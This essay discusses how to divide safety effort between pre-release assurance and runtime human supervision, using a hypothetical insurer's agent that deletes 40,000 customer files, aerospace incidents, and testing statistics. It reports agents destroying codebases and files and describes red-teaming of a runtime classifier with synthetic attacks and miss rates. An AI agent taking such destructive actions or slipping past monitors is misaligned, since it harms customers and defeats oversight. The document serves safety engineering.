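# Dividing safety effort between design-time assurance and runtime human supervision

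## The two kinds of safety effort

Two main kinds of effort protect against serious harm from automated systems such as aircraft software, insulin pumps, driverless cars and AI agents. Before release, people look for faults and try to show that the system is safe enough. After release, people approve its actions, watch it, and step in when something goes wrong. Both require money and scarce experts, so anyone who deploys such a system has to decide how much of each to do. Aviation and the process industries have faced this question for decades, and developers of AI models and agents now face it too.

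### One failure, from specification to harm

In a hypothetical case, an insurance company uses an AI agent (a program in which a language model plans a task and carries it out with software tools) to clear old customer files from its database each month. The written rule is to delete any file whose last activity was more than seven years ago. Some years earlier, the company bought a smaller rival and imported 40,000 of its files with the activity date blank. The database treats a blank date as the earliest possible date. On its first run, the agent deletes 1,200 files that are old and 40,000 that belong to paying customers. The next morning, staff tell customers who call about claims that the company has no record of them.

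| Moment | What happened | What could have stopped or limited it |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the rule | The rule did not mention blank dates | A reviewer who remembered the merger |
| Building the delete command | The command accepted any file | A proof that it can never remove a file with a recent premium payment |
| Testing | Every test file had a date | A tester who fed the agent malformed files on purpose |
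| Release | The agent got the whole database on day one | A first month on one branch's files |
| Planning the run | The agent met 40,000 blank dates and carried on | A question from the agent to a person |
| Approval | A clerk saw "Delete 41,200 inactive files?" and clicked yes | The same clerk, with a sample of the files on the screen |
| The run | Deletion took four minutes | An operator watching the count, or a software limit on the size of a run |
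| The next morning | A log and a backup existed | An auditor who read the log before the backup expired |

Real agents have done comparable damage. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda from more than 100 contributors in 13 countries, mentions an agent that deleted a software company's entire codebase in July 2025.

### Hazards, catch rates and miss rates

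Electropedia's *hazard* (2013), an entry in the International Electrotechnical Commission's vocabulary, defines a hazard as a potential source of harm. Leveson and Thomas (2018) give a more exact definition in *STPA Handbook*, a guide to analysing hazards in complex systems. As quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), they define a hazard as a system state or set of conditions that will lead to a loss when combined with worst-case conditions in the environment. On this definition, the insurer had a hazard from the day the agent got permission to delete files with blank dates, although the loss came later, with the first run. Work before release can remove a hazard before it causes a loss, while a supervisor usually encounters it as a failure already under way.

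A layer of protection is any check that can stop a failure before it causes harm. A layer's catch rate is the share of dangerous failures it stops, and its miss rate is the share it lets through. If twenty dangerous failures reach a layer and it stops fifteen, its catch rate is 75% and its miss rate is 25%.

Stopping an error takes more than noticing it. When no better measure exists, *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) suggests estimating the catch rate by multiplying coverage, detection and remediation. Suppose a clerk's approvals cover 80% of an agent's dangerous errors, the clerk spots half of the errors they review, and the company can halt or reverse 90% of those in time. The catch rate is then 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9, or 36%, which is well below any of the three individual rates.

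A catch rate also applies only to a particular set of failures. The same test suite might catch nearly every crash but no ambiguous instructions. Nor does a catch rate count false alarms. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) treats monitoring as signal detection, the task of telling signs of trouble from background noise, in which an observer can err by missing a real problem or by raising a false alarm. A supervisor who rejects every proposal has a catch rate of 100% but prevents the system from doing anything.

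### Design-time assurance

Design-time assurance is the work people do before release to find faults and show that a system is safe enough. It starts from a specification, which states what the system should do and under which assumptions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* distinguishes validation, which checks whether the specification meets the needs of users, developers or society, from verification, which checks whether the finished system meets the specification. The insurer's agent could have passed every test derived from the seven-year rule, because the fault was in a case the rule didn't cover.

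Specification review is meant to catch that sort of fault. People who know the work read the specification, ideally before anyone builds anything, and look for missing cases and false assumptions. This takes little equipment, but it requires the right reader, in this case someone who remembered how the rival's files had arrived.

In a formal proof, engineers state a required property mathematically and then show, usually with a computer checking the steps, that the program has it for every possible input. Testing covers only the inputs that somebody tried. A proof that the delete command never removes a file with a premium payment in the past year would have protected the 40,000 customers even though nobody had thought about blank dates. However, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) stress in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* that verification holds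 relative to the models, specifications and assumptions that engineers fixed at design time. If the payment records are wrong, the command can delete paying customers' files even though the proof is valid.

In red teaming, testers deliberately try to make a system fail or cause harm before others do. With a chatbot, they may look for prompts that draw out dangerous instructions. With an agent, they also test its surroundings, for example by corrupting data or hiding a command in a document. A red team can prove that a fault exists by finding it, but a search that finds nothing is much weaker evidence that the system has no faults, and its strength depends on how hard and how cleverly the team looked.

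Staged testing widens a system's exposure step by step, with a decision to proceed at each step. The insurer might have tested the system on a copy of the database, then at one branch, then across the whole company, moving on only if it found no wrong deletions. The later stages include some supervision, since people watch the system in real use. Staged testing is still design-time assurance, because each wider release depends on evidence from the earlier stages.

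### Runtime human supervision

Runtime human supervision means people approving, watching, advising or reviewing a system while it is in use, with the power to intervene. Gaube and colleagues add that the activity must be deliberate, with an organisation assigning someone to it and training them, so a customer who happens to notice a mistake is not a supervisor.

The usual phrase for runtime human supervision, "human in the loop", is too broad. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that the person may approve a plan, confirm a transaction, watch a stream of activity or investigate an incident, and that information, delay and workload differ between these roles. Four forms of supervision are worth distinguishing.

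A person can supervise a system by approving each action before the system takes it. The errors an approver can catch depend on what the screen shows. Someone who sees only the outline of a plan, for example, cannot find a wrong value in one of its commands. The approver also has to actually check the proposal. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) calls approval a gate and argues that it provides no oversight when people pass it as a matter of routine. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output or proposal without checking it enough, makes routine approval more likely.

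In watching and intervening, the system acts without waiting for a person, who follows along and can stop it, correct it or take over. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) uses the common name, "human on the loop". The person has to stay attentive through long stretches when nothing happens, and there has to be enough time between the first sign of trouble and the harm for them to notice, understand and act. According to TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*, a coding agent allegedly destroyed a developer's work at that rate, about 466 files a second. If a person watching had needed ten seconds to react, more than 4,600 files would already have been lost.

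A person can also answer when the system asks. In remote assistance for driverless vehicles, for example, a distant person gives information or advice while the vehicle does its own driving. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Singapore's governance framework for AI agents lists four occasions for requiring human approval: high stakes, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour, and limits that the user has set. The weakness of this approach is that the system may not ask when it should. The insurer's agent never asked because nothing in its software marked a blank date as a reason to ask. If an agent asks only after it has done something irreversible, the person has received a notification and has no control, in the terms of *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*.

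Finally, a person can review records afterwards. This limits the damage if the failure can still be undone, as when a bank finds a fraudulent payment in time to reverse it. Otherwise, it can only help with later cases. For example, a reviewer who sees a system's accuracy falling over several weeks can have it retrained, even though no single decision in the log looked alarming.

One product may mix these forms. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences and requires the user to watch while it works on sensitive sites such as email. It also declines some high-risk tasks, which is a designed limit that involves no supervisor. The person who confirms an action is also the person who wants the task done. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) notes that agents which ask their users for approval blur the line between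 user and overseer. The insurer's clerk was in that position if clearing the files was the clerk's own job.

Whatever form supervision takes, the supervisor must meet certain conditions for it to be effective. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) adopts an existing list of four: the power to act, enough knowledge to recognise the risk, self-control (which a person who is exhausted or drunk lacks), and the intention to do the job properly. The clerk had the power to stop the deletion with one click but lacked the knowledge to recognise the risk.

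### Software that watches software

An automated runtime monitor is software that checks a system's behaviour during use and can block or stop it without a person. The insurer's monitor could have been a single line that halted any run that would delete more than 5,000 files.

A fuller design is the Simplex architecture, which Zheng and colleagues adopt for vehicles, drones and robots that contain AI models. A capable but not fully verified controller proposes actions, and a monitor checks the situation against a set of safety conditions. If an action would take the system outside the safe region, a shield rejects or alters it. If the problem is more serious, a switch hands control to a second controller that is simple enough for engineers to verify, which brakes, hovers or takes a similarly simple action. Nearly everything the monitor relies on comes from work before release. Verification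 supplies the conditions, testing supplies many of the thresholds, and the system's architecture determines what information the monitor receives.

A software monitor doesn't fit neatly into either kind of effort. It is paid for before release, mostly in engineers' hours, but it provides protection during use. Counting it only as design-time assurance hides its ability to stop failures that nobody found before release, while counting it as supervision credits people with catching failures that the software caught. It makes more sense to treat the monitor as a separate layer with its own catch rate, and to charge the cost of building and testing it to design-time assurance.

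Monitors can share their designers' blind spots, some more than others. If the insurer had derived a monitor from the original rule, blocking the deletion of any file active within seven years, that monitor would have treated a blank date as the agent did and allowed all 40,000 deletions. The crude cap on the number of deletions does not depend on dates, so it would have halted the run.

A monitor also changes the other two jobs. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) describes the hope behind putting a checking gate in front of an unverified model. The safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use, would apply to the gate, so developers could retrain or replace the model without repeating the argument. According to the paper, this works only under certain conditions, which a widely used way of certifying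 such gates violates. The human supervisor's job shifts from watching everything to answering alarms, and someone often has to decide what happens after the monitor trips.

### Oversight and control

Much of the literature uses "oversight" and "control" loosely, and sometimes interchangeably, but Manheim and Homewood distinguish them. In their account, control is operational and acts before or during use to prevent failures. Their examples include programmed limits, formal verification, and a person who can shut the system down. Oversight is part of management and governance, or happens after the fact, or both, and it often works through detection, repair and incentives. They call the two together "supervision", so their term covers more than runtime human supervision.

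Control and oversight, as they define them, can each happen at design time or at runtime. They count proof as control and red teaming as oversight, though both happen before release, because when testers find a fault, somebody must still fix it or guard against it. During use, a person who only watches is doing oversight, while one who presses the stop button is exercising control.

Gaube and colleagues use the terms differently, with "human oversight" covering both monitoring and intervening, including the use of a stop button. A rule that demands "effective oversight" could therefore mean a person with a stop button or a yearly audit, depending on which definition the drafter had in mind. The distinction is useful for budgeting because finding a failure and stopping it are separate expenses. A red team is of very little use without engineers to fix what it finds, and so is an alarm without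 someone there to respond.

### The decision

The allocation problem is to divide a limited budget among design-time assurance, monitors and human supervision so that the expected yearly harm from a list of possible failures is as low as possible. For each failure, let *r* be the number of times a year it would cause harm if no safety layer stopped it, *h* the harm each time, and *m* the share of cases that get past all the layers. Expected yearly harm is the sum of *r* × *h* × *m* over the list. For example, a failure that would occur twice a year and cost $300,000 each time adds $60,000 to the sum if one case in ten gets through. The budget can pay for another layer, which reduces *m*, or for removing the fault altogether, which reduces *r*.

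The budget includes at least money, expert time and delay, which are hard to convert into one another. Expert time is often scarcer than money, since the few people who understand the system well enough to review its specification may also be the best people to supervise it. Each month of testing postpones the system's benefits, and if the old way of working also hurts people, that harm continues in the meantime.

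The two kinds of effort also differ in when the work is done. Suppose a thorough review of the insurer's specification and tests takes 300 hours, once. An approver who handles 200 requests a day at two minutes each spends 6 hours and 40 minutes a day, and reaches 300 hours after 45 working days. Supervision takes little work to start but continues for as long as the system runs. Design-time work is done up front, though updates require repeating some of it. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) assigns updates to a separate stage, "evolution-time" assurance, alongside design time and runtime.

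Three parties share the decision. The developer does most of the design-time work and also builds the screens and stop buttons that supervisors depend on. The operator, the organisation that uses the system, chooses the form of supervision and pays the supervisors. The regulator sets minimums. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems, and safety standards rank protective measures in order of preference. Each party can shift costs to another. For example, a developer who does little testing and writes "a human must review all outputs" in the manual shifts part of the cost of safety to the operator, who may not have budgeted for it.

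Manheim and Homewood argue that meaningful supervision is sometimes impossible, and that whoever deploys a system must justify why the methods in place are sufficient for the risk. If no split of the safety budget brings the expected harm low enough, the operator can give the system a smaller job, such as listing old files for a person to delete, or leave it switched off, instead of spending the budget on making this release safe.

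## Sorting failures by what could catch them

The first step in dividing safety effort is to list the ways the system could cause harm and ask whether each failure could show up before release, whether a person would see a sign of it in use, and whether that person would have time to act.

Design-time assurance might catch a failure that shows some sign before release. Human supervision might catch one that shows a sign after release, but only if a person has enough time to act on it. If there is too little time for a person, a software monitor may be fast enough. If the failure gives no sign before or after release, the operator can only limit what the system can damage, for example by removing its permission to delete files.

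The second question is easy to answer too generously. Prokop's *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance* sorts 55 software incidents from 1962 to 2023, nine-tenths of them in aerospace. The software produced wrong output in 85% of them and no output in only 15%. Wrong output is harder to notice than a stopped program because it often looks correct.

### Seven classes of failure

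Seven classes of failure can serve as prompts when drawing up the list. The first is a wrong or missing specification. The chapter *Control* in *What Went Wrong?* describes a water supply whose pressure was normally high enough for firefighting. If the pressure fell, an alarm sounded and staff switched to another supply. Then someone shut off the water by mistake, and the pressure trapped in the pipe kept the alarm from sounding. The alarm worked as specified, by detecting low pressure, but its designers needed to know whether there was any water.

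In a coding error, the specification is right but the program doesn't follow it. In 1991 a Patriot missile battery failed to intercept a Scud because a rounding error had grown as the system ran, and 28 soldiers died. Prokop judges that a restart would have cleared the error, but the crew would have needed a reason to restart.

Two parts that each work as their builders intended can still fail together when one is built on a false assumption about the other. For example, NASA lost Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because of a mix-up between metric and imperial units.

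Rare combinations of conditions are hard to test because there are so many of them. A system with 200 components has 200 possible single failures and 19,900 possible pairs. In *Operational Anomalies as a Cause of Safety-Critical Requirements Evolution* (2003), Lutz and Mikulski of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory describe a spacecraft on which a unit and its backup both failed. The double failure overflowed a message queue and made the computer restart.

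Software that has worked well for years can also fail when its environment changes. When F-22 fighters first deployed across the International Date Line in 2007, their computers crashed and they lost navigation and communication. Prokop asks whether a realistic test would have been a better way to find this problem than a written requirement about the date line.

Updates introduce new faults, including updates meant to fix old ones. *Persistent Software Errors* (Glass, 1981) examined 200 errors from two military aircraft projects whose software was already in service. Seventeen arose from attempts to correct another error, and 11 were faulty patches. Glass's example of a faulty patch sends the program to memory address 14000 instead of 14004.

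The last class is slow harm that is visible only in aggregate. Suppose the insurer from the earlier example also uses an agent to settle claims, and the agent underpays customers of the acquired company by 3%. Each settlement letter looks reasonable, and only a comparison of thousands of payments would show the pattern.

| Class and example | Could it show before release? | Would a person see a sign in use? | Would there be time to act? |
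|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong or missing specification: the water alarm | Yes, if a reviewer asks what happens when someone closes the valve | No, the pressure looks normal | Yes, until there is a fire |
| Coding error: the Patriot's rounding error | Yes, in a test that runs for long enough | Only if the crew checks the system's accuracy | Before an attack, but hardly during one |
| False assumption at an interface: Mars Climate Orbiter's units | Yes, in a test that joins the two parts | Only by checking the flight path against a separate calculation | Yes, months |
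| Rare combination: a unit and its backup both fail | Sometimes, but there are too many combinations to try | Yes, the computer restarts | Often, if the craft can wait in a safe mode |
| Changed environment: the date line | Yes, if testers simulate the crossing | Yes, navigation and communication fail | Yes, if the pilots can still fly the aircraft |
| Fault from an update: the wrong address | Yes, if engineers repeat the old tests | It depends on what the program does next | Yes, if the operator can quickly restore the old version |
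| Slow harm: the 3% underpayment | Yes, in a trial on past claims that compares groups of customers | Not in any single case | Yes, months |

The answers apply only to the examples, not to every failure in the same class. Another coding error might crash the program in the first minute, where everyone would see it. So the list needs specific failures. One failure may belong in two rows, since some of the anomalies Lutz and Mikulski studied had several equally important causes.

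### Where the faults came from

Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), sorted 34 incidents involving industrial control systems by the phase of the system's life in which the primary cause arose. HSE's *Out of control* (2003) keeps this analysis from its 1995 first edition. According to FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe*, the primary cause was inadequate specification in 44% of the incidents, changes after commissioning (the point at which a system enters service) in 20%, design and implementation in 15%, operation and maintenance in 15%, and installation and commissioning in 6%.

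About 65% of the causes were therefore present before the systems started work. Design-time assurance might have caught even more of them, because engineers can also review and test later changes before installing them. However, 34 incidents is a small sample. Even if HSE had drawn them at random, the true share of specification failures could be anywhere from about 29% to 61%, and HSE is unlikely to have done so for a booklet of case studies meant to raise awareness. *Learning from incidents involving electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (Bowell, Cleland and Emmet, 2002) describes plans for a successor to the booklet with more incidents.

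*Empirical Analysis of Safety-Critical Anomalies During Operations* (Lutz and Mikulski, 2004) covers systems already in use and closely watched by people. It classifies 199 critical anomalies on seven spacecraft launched between 1989 and 1999. Operators filed a report whenever a system behaved differently from what they expected, whether or not anything was broken.

In a third of the cases, the trigger was a hardware failure, recovery from an earlier fault, or a special procedure such as calibrating an instrument. Only 36 of the 199 anomalies (18%) occurred during a critical phase such as launch, entry into orbit or landing, so a project that fully staffed its control room only during those phases would have been short of people for most of the anomalies.

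The remedy was often to change what people did. Engineers changed procedures or documentation in 61 cases, ground software in 45 and spacecraft software in 44. The 2003 companion study, which covers 189 of the most critical anomalies, examines the 44 spacecraft software changes in more detail. Fifteen corrected only the code, nine corrected the design and two repaired faulty patches. Eleven added a new requirement rather than correcting a wrong one, seven to handle rare events and four to make up for hardware that had failed or misbehaved.

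Lutz and Mikulski doubt that better requirements work could easily have prevented these changes, although they recommend more exploration of fault scenarios. Human supervision worked well in some such cases. In November 1999 the spacecraft Deep Space 1 lost its star tracker, the instrument that determined its orientation. Engineers sent up new software that used the on-board camera instead. They had a clear sign of the failure and enough time to respond, and they could change the system from the ground.

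### What a proof leaves out

Formal proof is the most demanding form of design-time assurance, so the faults that survive it are informative. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each runs across several computers that must keep their data consistent, and each came with a computer-checked proof.

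They found 16 bugs. Eleven were in or around the "shim layer", the mostly unverified code that connects the proved program to the network and the disk. Three were in the verification tools and two in specifications. In more than eight months of searching, they found none in the protocols, the rules the computers use to coordinate, even though protocols are known to be hard to implement correctly.

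The proofs seem to have worked where the engineers applied them, and the failures came from the assumptions around them. Verdi's server was written as if one network read would return a client's whole request, and it crashed when only part arrived. It also erased its old snapshot before it had safely written the new one, so a crash at that moment destroyed data.

One of the specification bugs was in IronFleet. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines of its code so that the program no longer recognised duplicate requests. It still passed verification, because the specification didn't require each request to take effect only once. In a bank's system, a payment request that arrived twice could then go through twice. The developers replied that they had never understood the guarantee to include this property, and they added a comment to the code to make that clear.

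Three prototypes and 16 bugs are not enough to estimate how often verified systems fail, and bugs may remain in places where the team looked less closely. The team also built a set of tests that detects 13 of the 16 bugs, partly by dropping, duplicating and reordering messages. The same bugs inspired the tests, so this result doesn't show what share of new bugs they would catch. A proof that covers more of the system can also help. IronFleet had the fewest unverified parts of the three systems, and the team found no shim-layer bugs in it.

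### Can supervisors catch a wrong specification?

A proof or test based on a specification won't catch errors in the specification or its assumptions, as with the insurer's seven-year rule. Runtime supervisors won't necessarily catch these errors either, even though they see the system at work in the real world.

But supervisors will accept the same wrong behaviour if they judge the system by a manual, a training course or an alarm that came from the same specification. An operator who trusted the water alarm had no reason to worry, although opening a hydrant would have revealed the problem at once.

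Supervisors therefore catch specification errors only if they have an independent idea of correct behaviour, which may come from experience of the work, a separate measurement or their own calculation. The insurer's clerk needed only a rough idea of how many customers had left seven years earlier to question a request to delete 41,200 files. One way to check for this is to ask supervisors, before they see the system's answer, what it should do in a particular case and how they know.

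An operator's independent idea of how the software should behave can also be wrong. In eight of the 199 spacecraft anomalies, the software had behaved correctly and the operator had expected something else. When the operator expects the wrong behaviour and the software produces it, nobody reports an anomaly, so Lutz and Mikulski could not have counted such cases.

Independence is just as useful before release. A reviewer who knows the work can catch a case missing from the specification before the system runs. Engineers can also test the specification, as Fonseca and colleagues did with a tool that disables parts of a program and checks whether the proof still passes. If it does, the specification may have left something out. Prokop applies similar reasoning to backup software. Missing code accounted for 40% of the 55 incidents, and a second program written from the same requirements could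 easily lack the same code.

### The selection problem

Incident collections omit the faults that engineers removed before release, so they are a poor guide to how common each class of fault is or how many faults each kind of safety effort catches.

Suppose a project starts with 100 specification faults and 100 coding errors. Review and testing remove 60 of the specification faults and 90 of the coding errors. If every remaining fault causes one incident, the incident records will show 40 specification faults and 10 coding errors. A manager who saw only these records might conclude that specification faults are four times as common and cut the testing budget, even though testing is why so few coding errors remain. The records help in deciding which checks to add, because they show what the existing checks miss, but they are little help in deciding which checks are safe to cut.

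*Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems* (acolyer, 2017) summarises an earlier study by Lutz of 87 safety-related errors on Voyager and 122 on Galileo, all found by testers before the spacecraft went into use. According to Lutz and Mikulski, most of the critical anomalies in that testing phase involved requirements or interfaces, while only 11 of the 189 critical anomalies after launch led to new requirements. They take this difference as a sign that testing is effective at removing such faults. The comparison is loose because the two studies cover mostly different spacecraft, but the post-launch records alone would have made work on requirements look unimportant.

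Successful supervision goes unrecorded in the same way. Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues (2019) warn in *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation* that, without data on what people do to make routine flights succeed, safety decisions rest on a small and unrepresentative sample. Accident analyses implicate human error in up to 80% of accidents, and some people cite this figure to argue for removing pilots. Yet pilots manage aircraft malfunctions on 20% of normal flights. Holbrook and Null trace that figure to observations of crews at work.

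ALPA's *The Important Data You Don't See* (2024), from a pilots' union, combines the two percentages with worldwide jet data for 2007 to 2016, when there were about 629,000 successful flights for each accident. If pilots intervened on 20 percent of those flights, there were about 126,000 flights with an intervention per accident. Dividing by 0.8, the share of accidents to which human error contributed, gives more than 157,000 interventions for each such accident. This figure shows how much supervision accident files leave out, but it doesn't measure how many accidents pilots prevented, since many of the malfunctions would have done no harm if the crew had left them alone.

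Medical-device recall records, a common source on root causes, have the same gap. To estimate catch rates, an organisation also has to record the faults that reviewers and testers removed and the occasions when a supervisor stepped in, and sort both into the same classes as its incidents.

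## Estimating what checks before release can show

A list of possible failures helps in dividing safety effort only if it includes an estimate of how often each failure would still happen after release. The simplest way to estimate this is to test the system on a sample of the situations in which it will be used, then divide the number of failures by the number of trials. If there are no failures, this gives an estimated rate of zero, which is too optimistic.

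### What a clean test shows

Suppose a system fails with probability *p* on each trial, and the trials are independent, so a failure on one makes a failure on another neither more nor less likely. The system gets through one trial with probability 1 − *p*, and through all *n* trials with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

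(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If *n* trials produce no failures, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n*, or 3% after 100 trials. The 99% limit is about 4.6/*n*. If one trial fails, the 95% limit rises to about 4.7/*n*.

The true rate may be far below this limit. But a run without failures is weaker evidence than it seems. A system that fails one time in fifty would still pass 100 trials in a row about 13% of the time. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) consider an observer who knows only that a program has run for 1,000 hours without failing. For that observer, the program has an even chance of failing within the next 1,000 hours and only a 9% chance of lasting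 another 10,000.

The number of trials the rule requires depends on the claim. To show that its agent wrongly deletes fewer than one file in 100,000, the insurer would need 300,000 trials without an error. Checking them would take 10,000 hours if a person spent two minutes on each, or three and a half days if a program could compare each choice with a known right answer in one second. For claims of this size, most of the work is often in telling right answers from wrong ones.

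Road deaths are much rarer. Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that a fleet of driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate is no higher than the American rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years to do this. Waymo's driverless cars took years of public service to cover about that distance. Measuring the death rate to within 20%, instead of just putting a limit on it, would take 8.8 billion miles.

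For critical equipment in civil aircraft, a common requirement is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Showing by testing that equipment meets this requirement takes 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years. Running a thousand test rigs at once would still take 342 years. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that, at the required rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure from one system over 30 years. The requirement isn't excessive, because each aircraft has many critical systems.

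### The case against relying on tests

Two papers published in 1993 argued that testing alone cannot establish such rates. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* set an even stricter target, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission. A system that just met this target would fail once every 10 billion hours on average. Engineers testing 10,000 copies at once would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

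Engineers had hoped to shorten the wait by extrapolating. They test a program until it fails, fix the fault, test again, and use the lengthening gaps between failures to predict how reliable the program will become. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from six programs in an earlier experiment. For one program, they projected that engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and that finding the 23rd would take 340,000 years. Across all six, the projected time to find the last bug ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

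Littlewood and Strigini explain that testing brings diminishing returns because faults that cause frequent failures show up early and get fixed, leaving those that rarely show up. In one command and control system, the total testing time between the 40th and the 130th failure grew nearly twelvefold, while the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. Only another long run without failures can show that a fix hasn't introduced a worse fault.

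Engineers also hoped to make software more reliable by having separate teams write three versions of a program and using the majority output. If each version fails once in 10,000 hours and they fail independently, two versions should fail together about three times in 100 million hours. But Butler and Finelli point out that testing cannot confirm this independence. If joint failures happened once in 100,000 hours, a year of testing would probably reveal none, and the engineers would believe the system was more than 300 times as reliable as it was.

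### Can other evidence fill the gap?

A developer who has built similar systems that worked well does not start from complete ignorance, but Littlewood and Strigini give this record little weight. If a development method has succeeded on all ten of its past projects, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it misses the target on the next is 1 in 12, even if the new project is just like the old ones. Adding a long test without failures improves the estimate, but not dramatically.

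Simple designs are a better solution, because engineers may be able to argue that a small program has no dangerous faults at all. Suppose they are 90% sure of this for a piece of aircraft software. The chance of even one failure in the whole life of the fleet is then at most 10%, about what the one-in-a-billion requirement allows, although nobody has measured an hourly rate. If the engineers are wrong, the software might fail every month, but ordinary testing is good at finding faults that frequent. In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini favour collecting more evidence of this kind. They note that the protection system of a nuclear plant can in principle be a few lines of code with no operating system. The insurer's cap on deletions is just as simple, but the language model inside its agent is far more complex.

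Formal proof can provide similar confidence, though only about the property proved. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini thought that proofs might one day give practically complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but that they did not yet do so for any problem.

The other reply is to test faster than real time, which works well for systems that act rarely. By Butler and Finelli's arithmetic, if each test takes a tenth of a second, a system that receives one input a day could meet their target in 1.3 years of testing. A flight control system receives ten or more inputs a second and would need over a million years. They add that checking whether an answer is right often takes longer than producing it.

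Computers have since become much cheaper. A company with 10,000 simulators, each running 1,000 times faster than real time, could log 3 billion hours in under two weeks. Littlewood and Strigini agree that such testing has become feasible, but the main doubt is then whether the simulator and the program that checks the results can be trusted. More simulated hours won't reduce a one-in-a-thousand chance that the simulator leaves out a condition that matters.

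The 1993 arguments are still sound for the rarest failures, but they don't set a ceiling for every system. Littlewood and Strigini complain that others attribute such a ceiling to them, often at one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case, and that those who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. An organisation deploying an AI agent will often be satisfied with a claim like one failure in 100,000 demands. It can run enough trials to support that claim, but making them resemble real use is harder.

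### What red teaming measures

A red team picks hard cases on purpose, so the share of its attempts that succeed doesn't measure how often the system fails in ordinary use. That rate depends on how often each kind of situation comes up and how often the system fails in each. Suppose an agent fails on 7% of malformed files and 0.01% of normal ones. If one file in 1,000 is malformed, the agent fails about once in 5,900 files. If one in ten is malformed, it fails about once in 140. A red team that tested only malformed files would report 7% in both cases.

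Red teaming is better suited to finding failures and checking whether a repair has worked. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an example. In auto mode, a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) reviews a coding agent's proposed actions at runtime and blocks dangerous ones. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions to see which the classifier would miss.

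Apollo gave Anthropic a set of successful attacks with recommendations. Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment it was protecting. Apollo then tested it again on attacks Anthropic had never seen. This matters because a developer can easily block the examples it was given without fixing the underlying weakness.

The stronger classifier caught about half of the attacks that it had previously missed. It also missed about 2% of those it had previously caught, which a retest on only the old misses would not have shown. The overall miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The 7% figure combines shared and held-out attacks, so it may understate the miss rate on new ones. Anthropic warns that 7% isn't the miss rate on real traffic, because the attacks were designed to find the classifier's weak points and were more malicious than anything the agent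 would do unprompted.

For budgeting, the 7% is a rough miss rate only for deliberate attacks like those in the test. To estimate yearly harm, the operator also needs to know how often such attacks will happen, which no red team can measure. The 7% could also be too low if real attackers have more than two weeks and learn from their failures.

Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) gives no miss rates, but it lists useful design questions that the work raised, such as what counts as a user's authorisation and how much a monitor should see. Too little information makes a monitor's judgements unreliable, while too much slows it down and gives attackers more ways to influence it.

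### What reviews and proofs assume

Two reviewers who check a specification separately can roughly estimate how many faults they have both missed, although specification review doesn't produce a failure rate either. Suppose one finds 12 faults and the other finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the faults on the first reviewer's list, which suggests that the second reviewer's 10 are about half of all the faults. That makes about 20 in total. Together they found 16, so about 4 remain. This assumes that all the faults are equally easy to find and that the reviewers don't tend to miss the same ones. If neither of the insurer's reviewers knew about the merger, the blank dates would be on neither list, and the estimate would be too low.

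Doubt about a proof is about its assumptions, and the 3/*n* rule doesn't apply because a proof isn't a sample of trials. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) lists three things that people still have to trust when a computer has checked the proof: the definitions, the model of the machine that runs the program, and the proof checker. Keles wants people to name the properties they have proved instead of calling software "formally verified".

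AI agents wrote a compression program and proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original, for files under a gigabyte. The blogger kirancodes then had another AI agent run the program more than 105 million times on automatically varied inputs (*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*). The runs exposed no memory errors in the program's own code, but they did expose one in the supporting software, which the proof assumed was correct, and a crash in the part that reads archive files, which nobody had verified. The bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found in verified distributed systems were in similar places.

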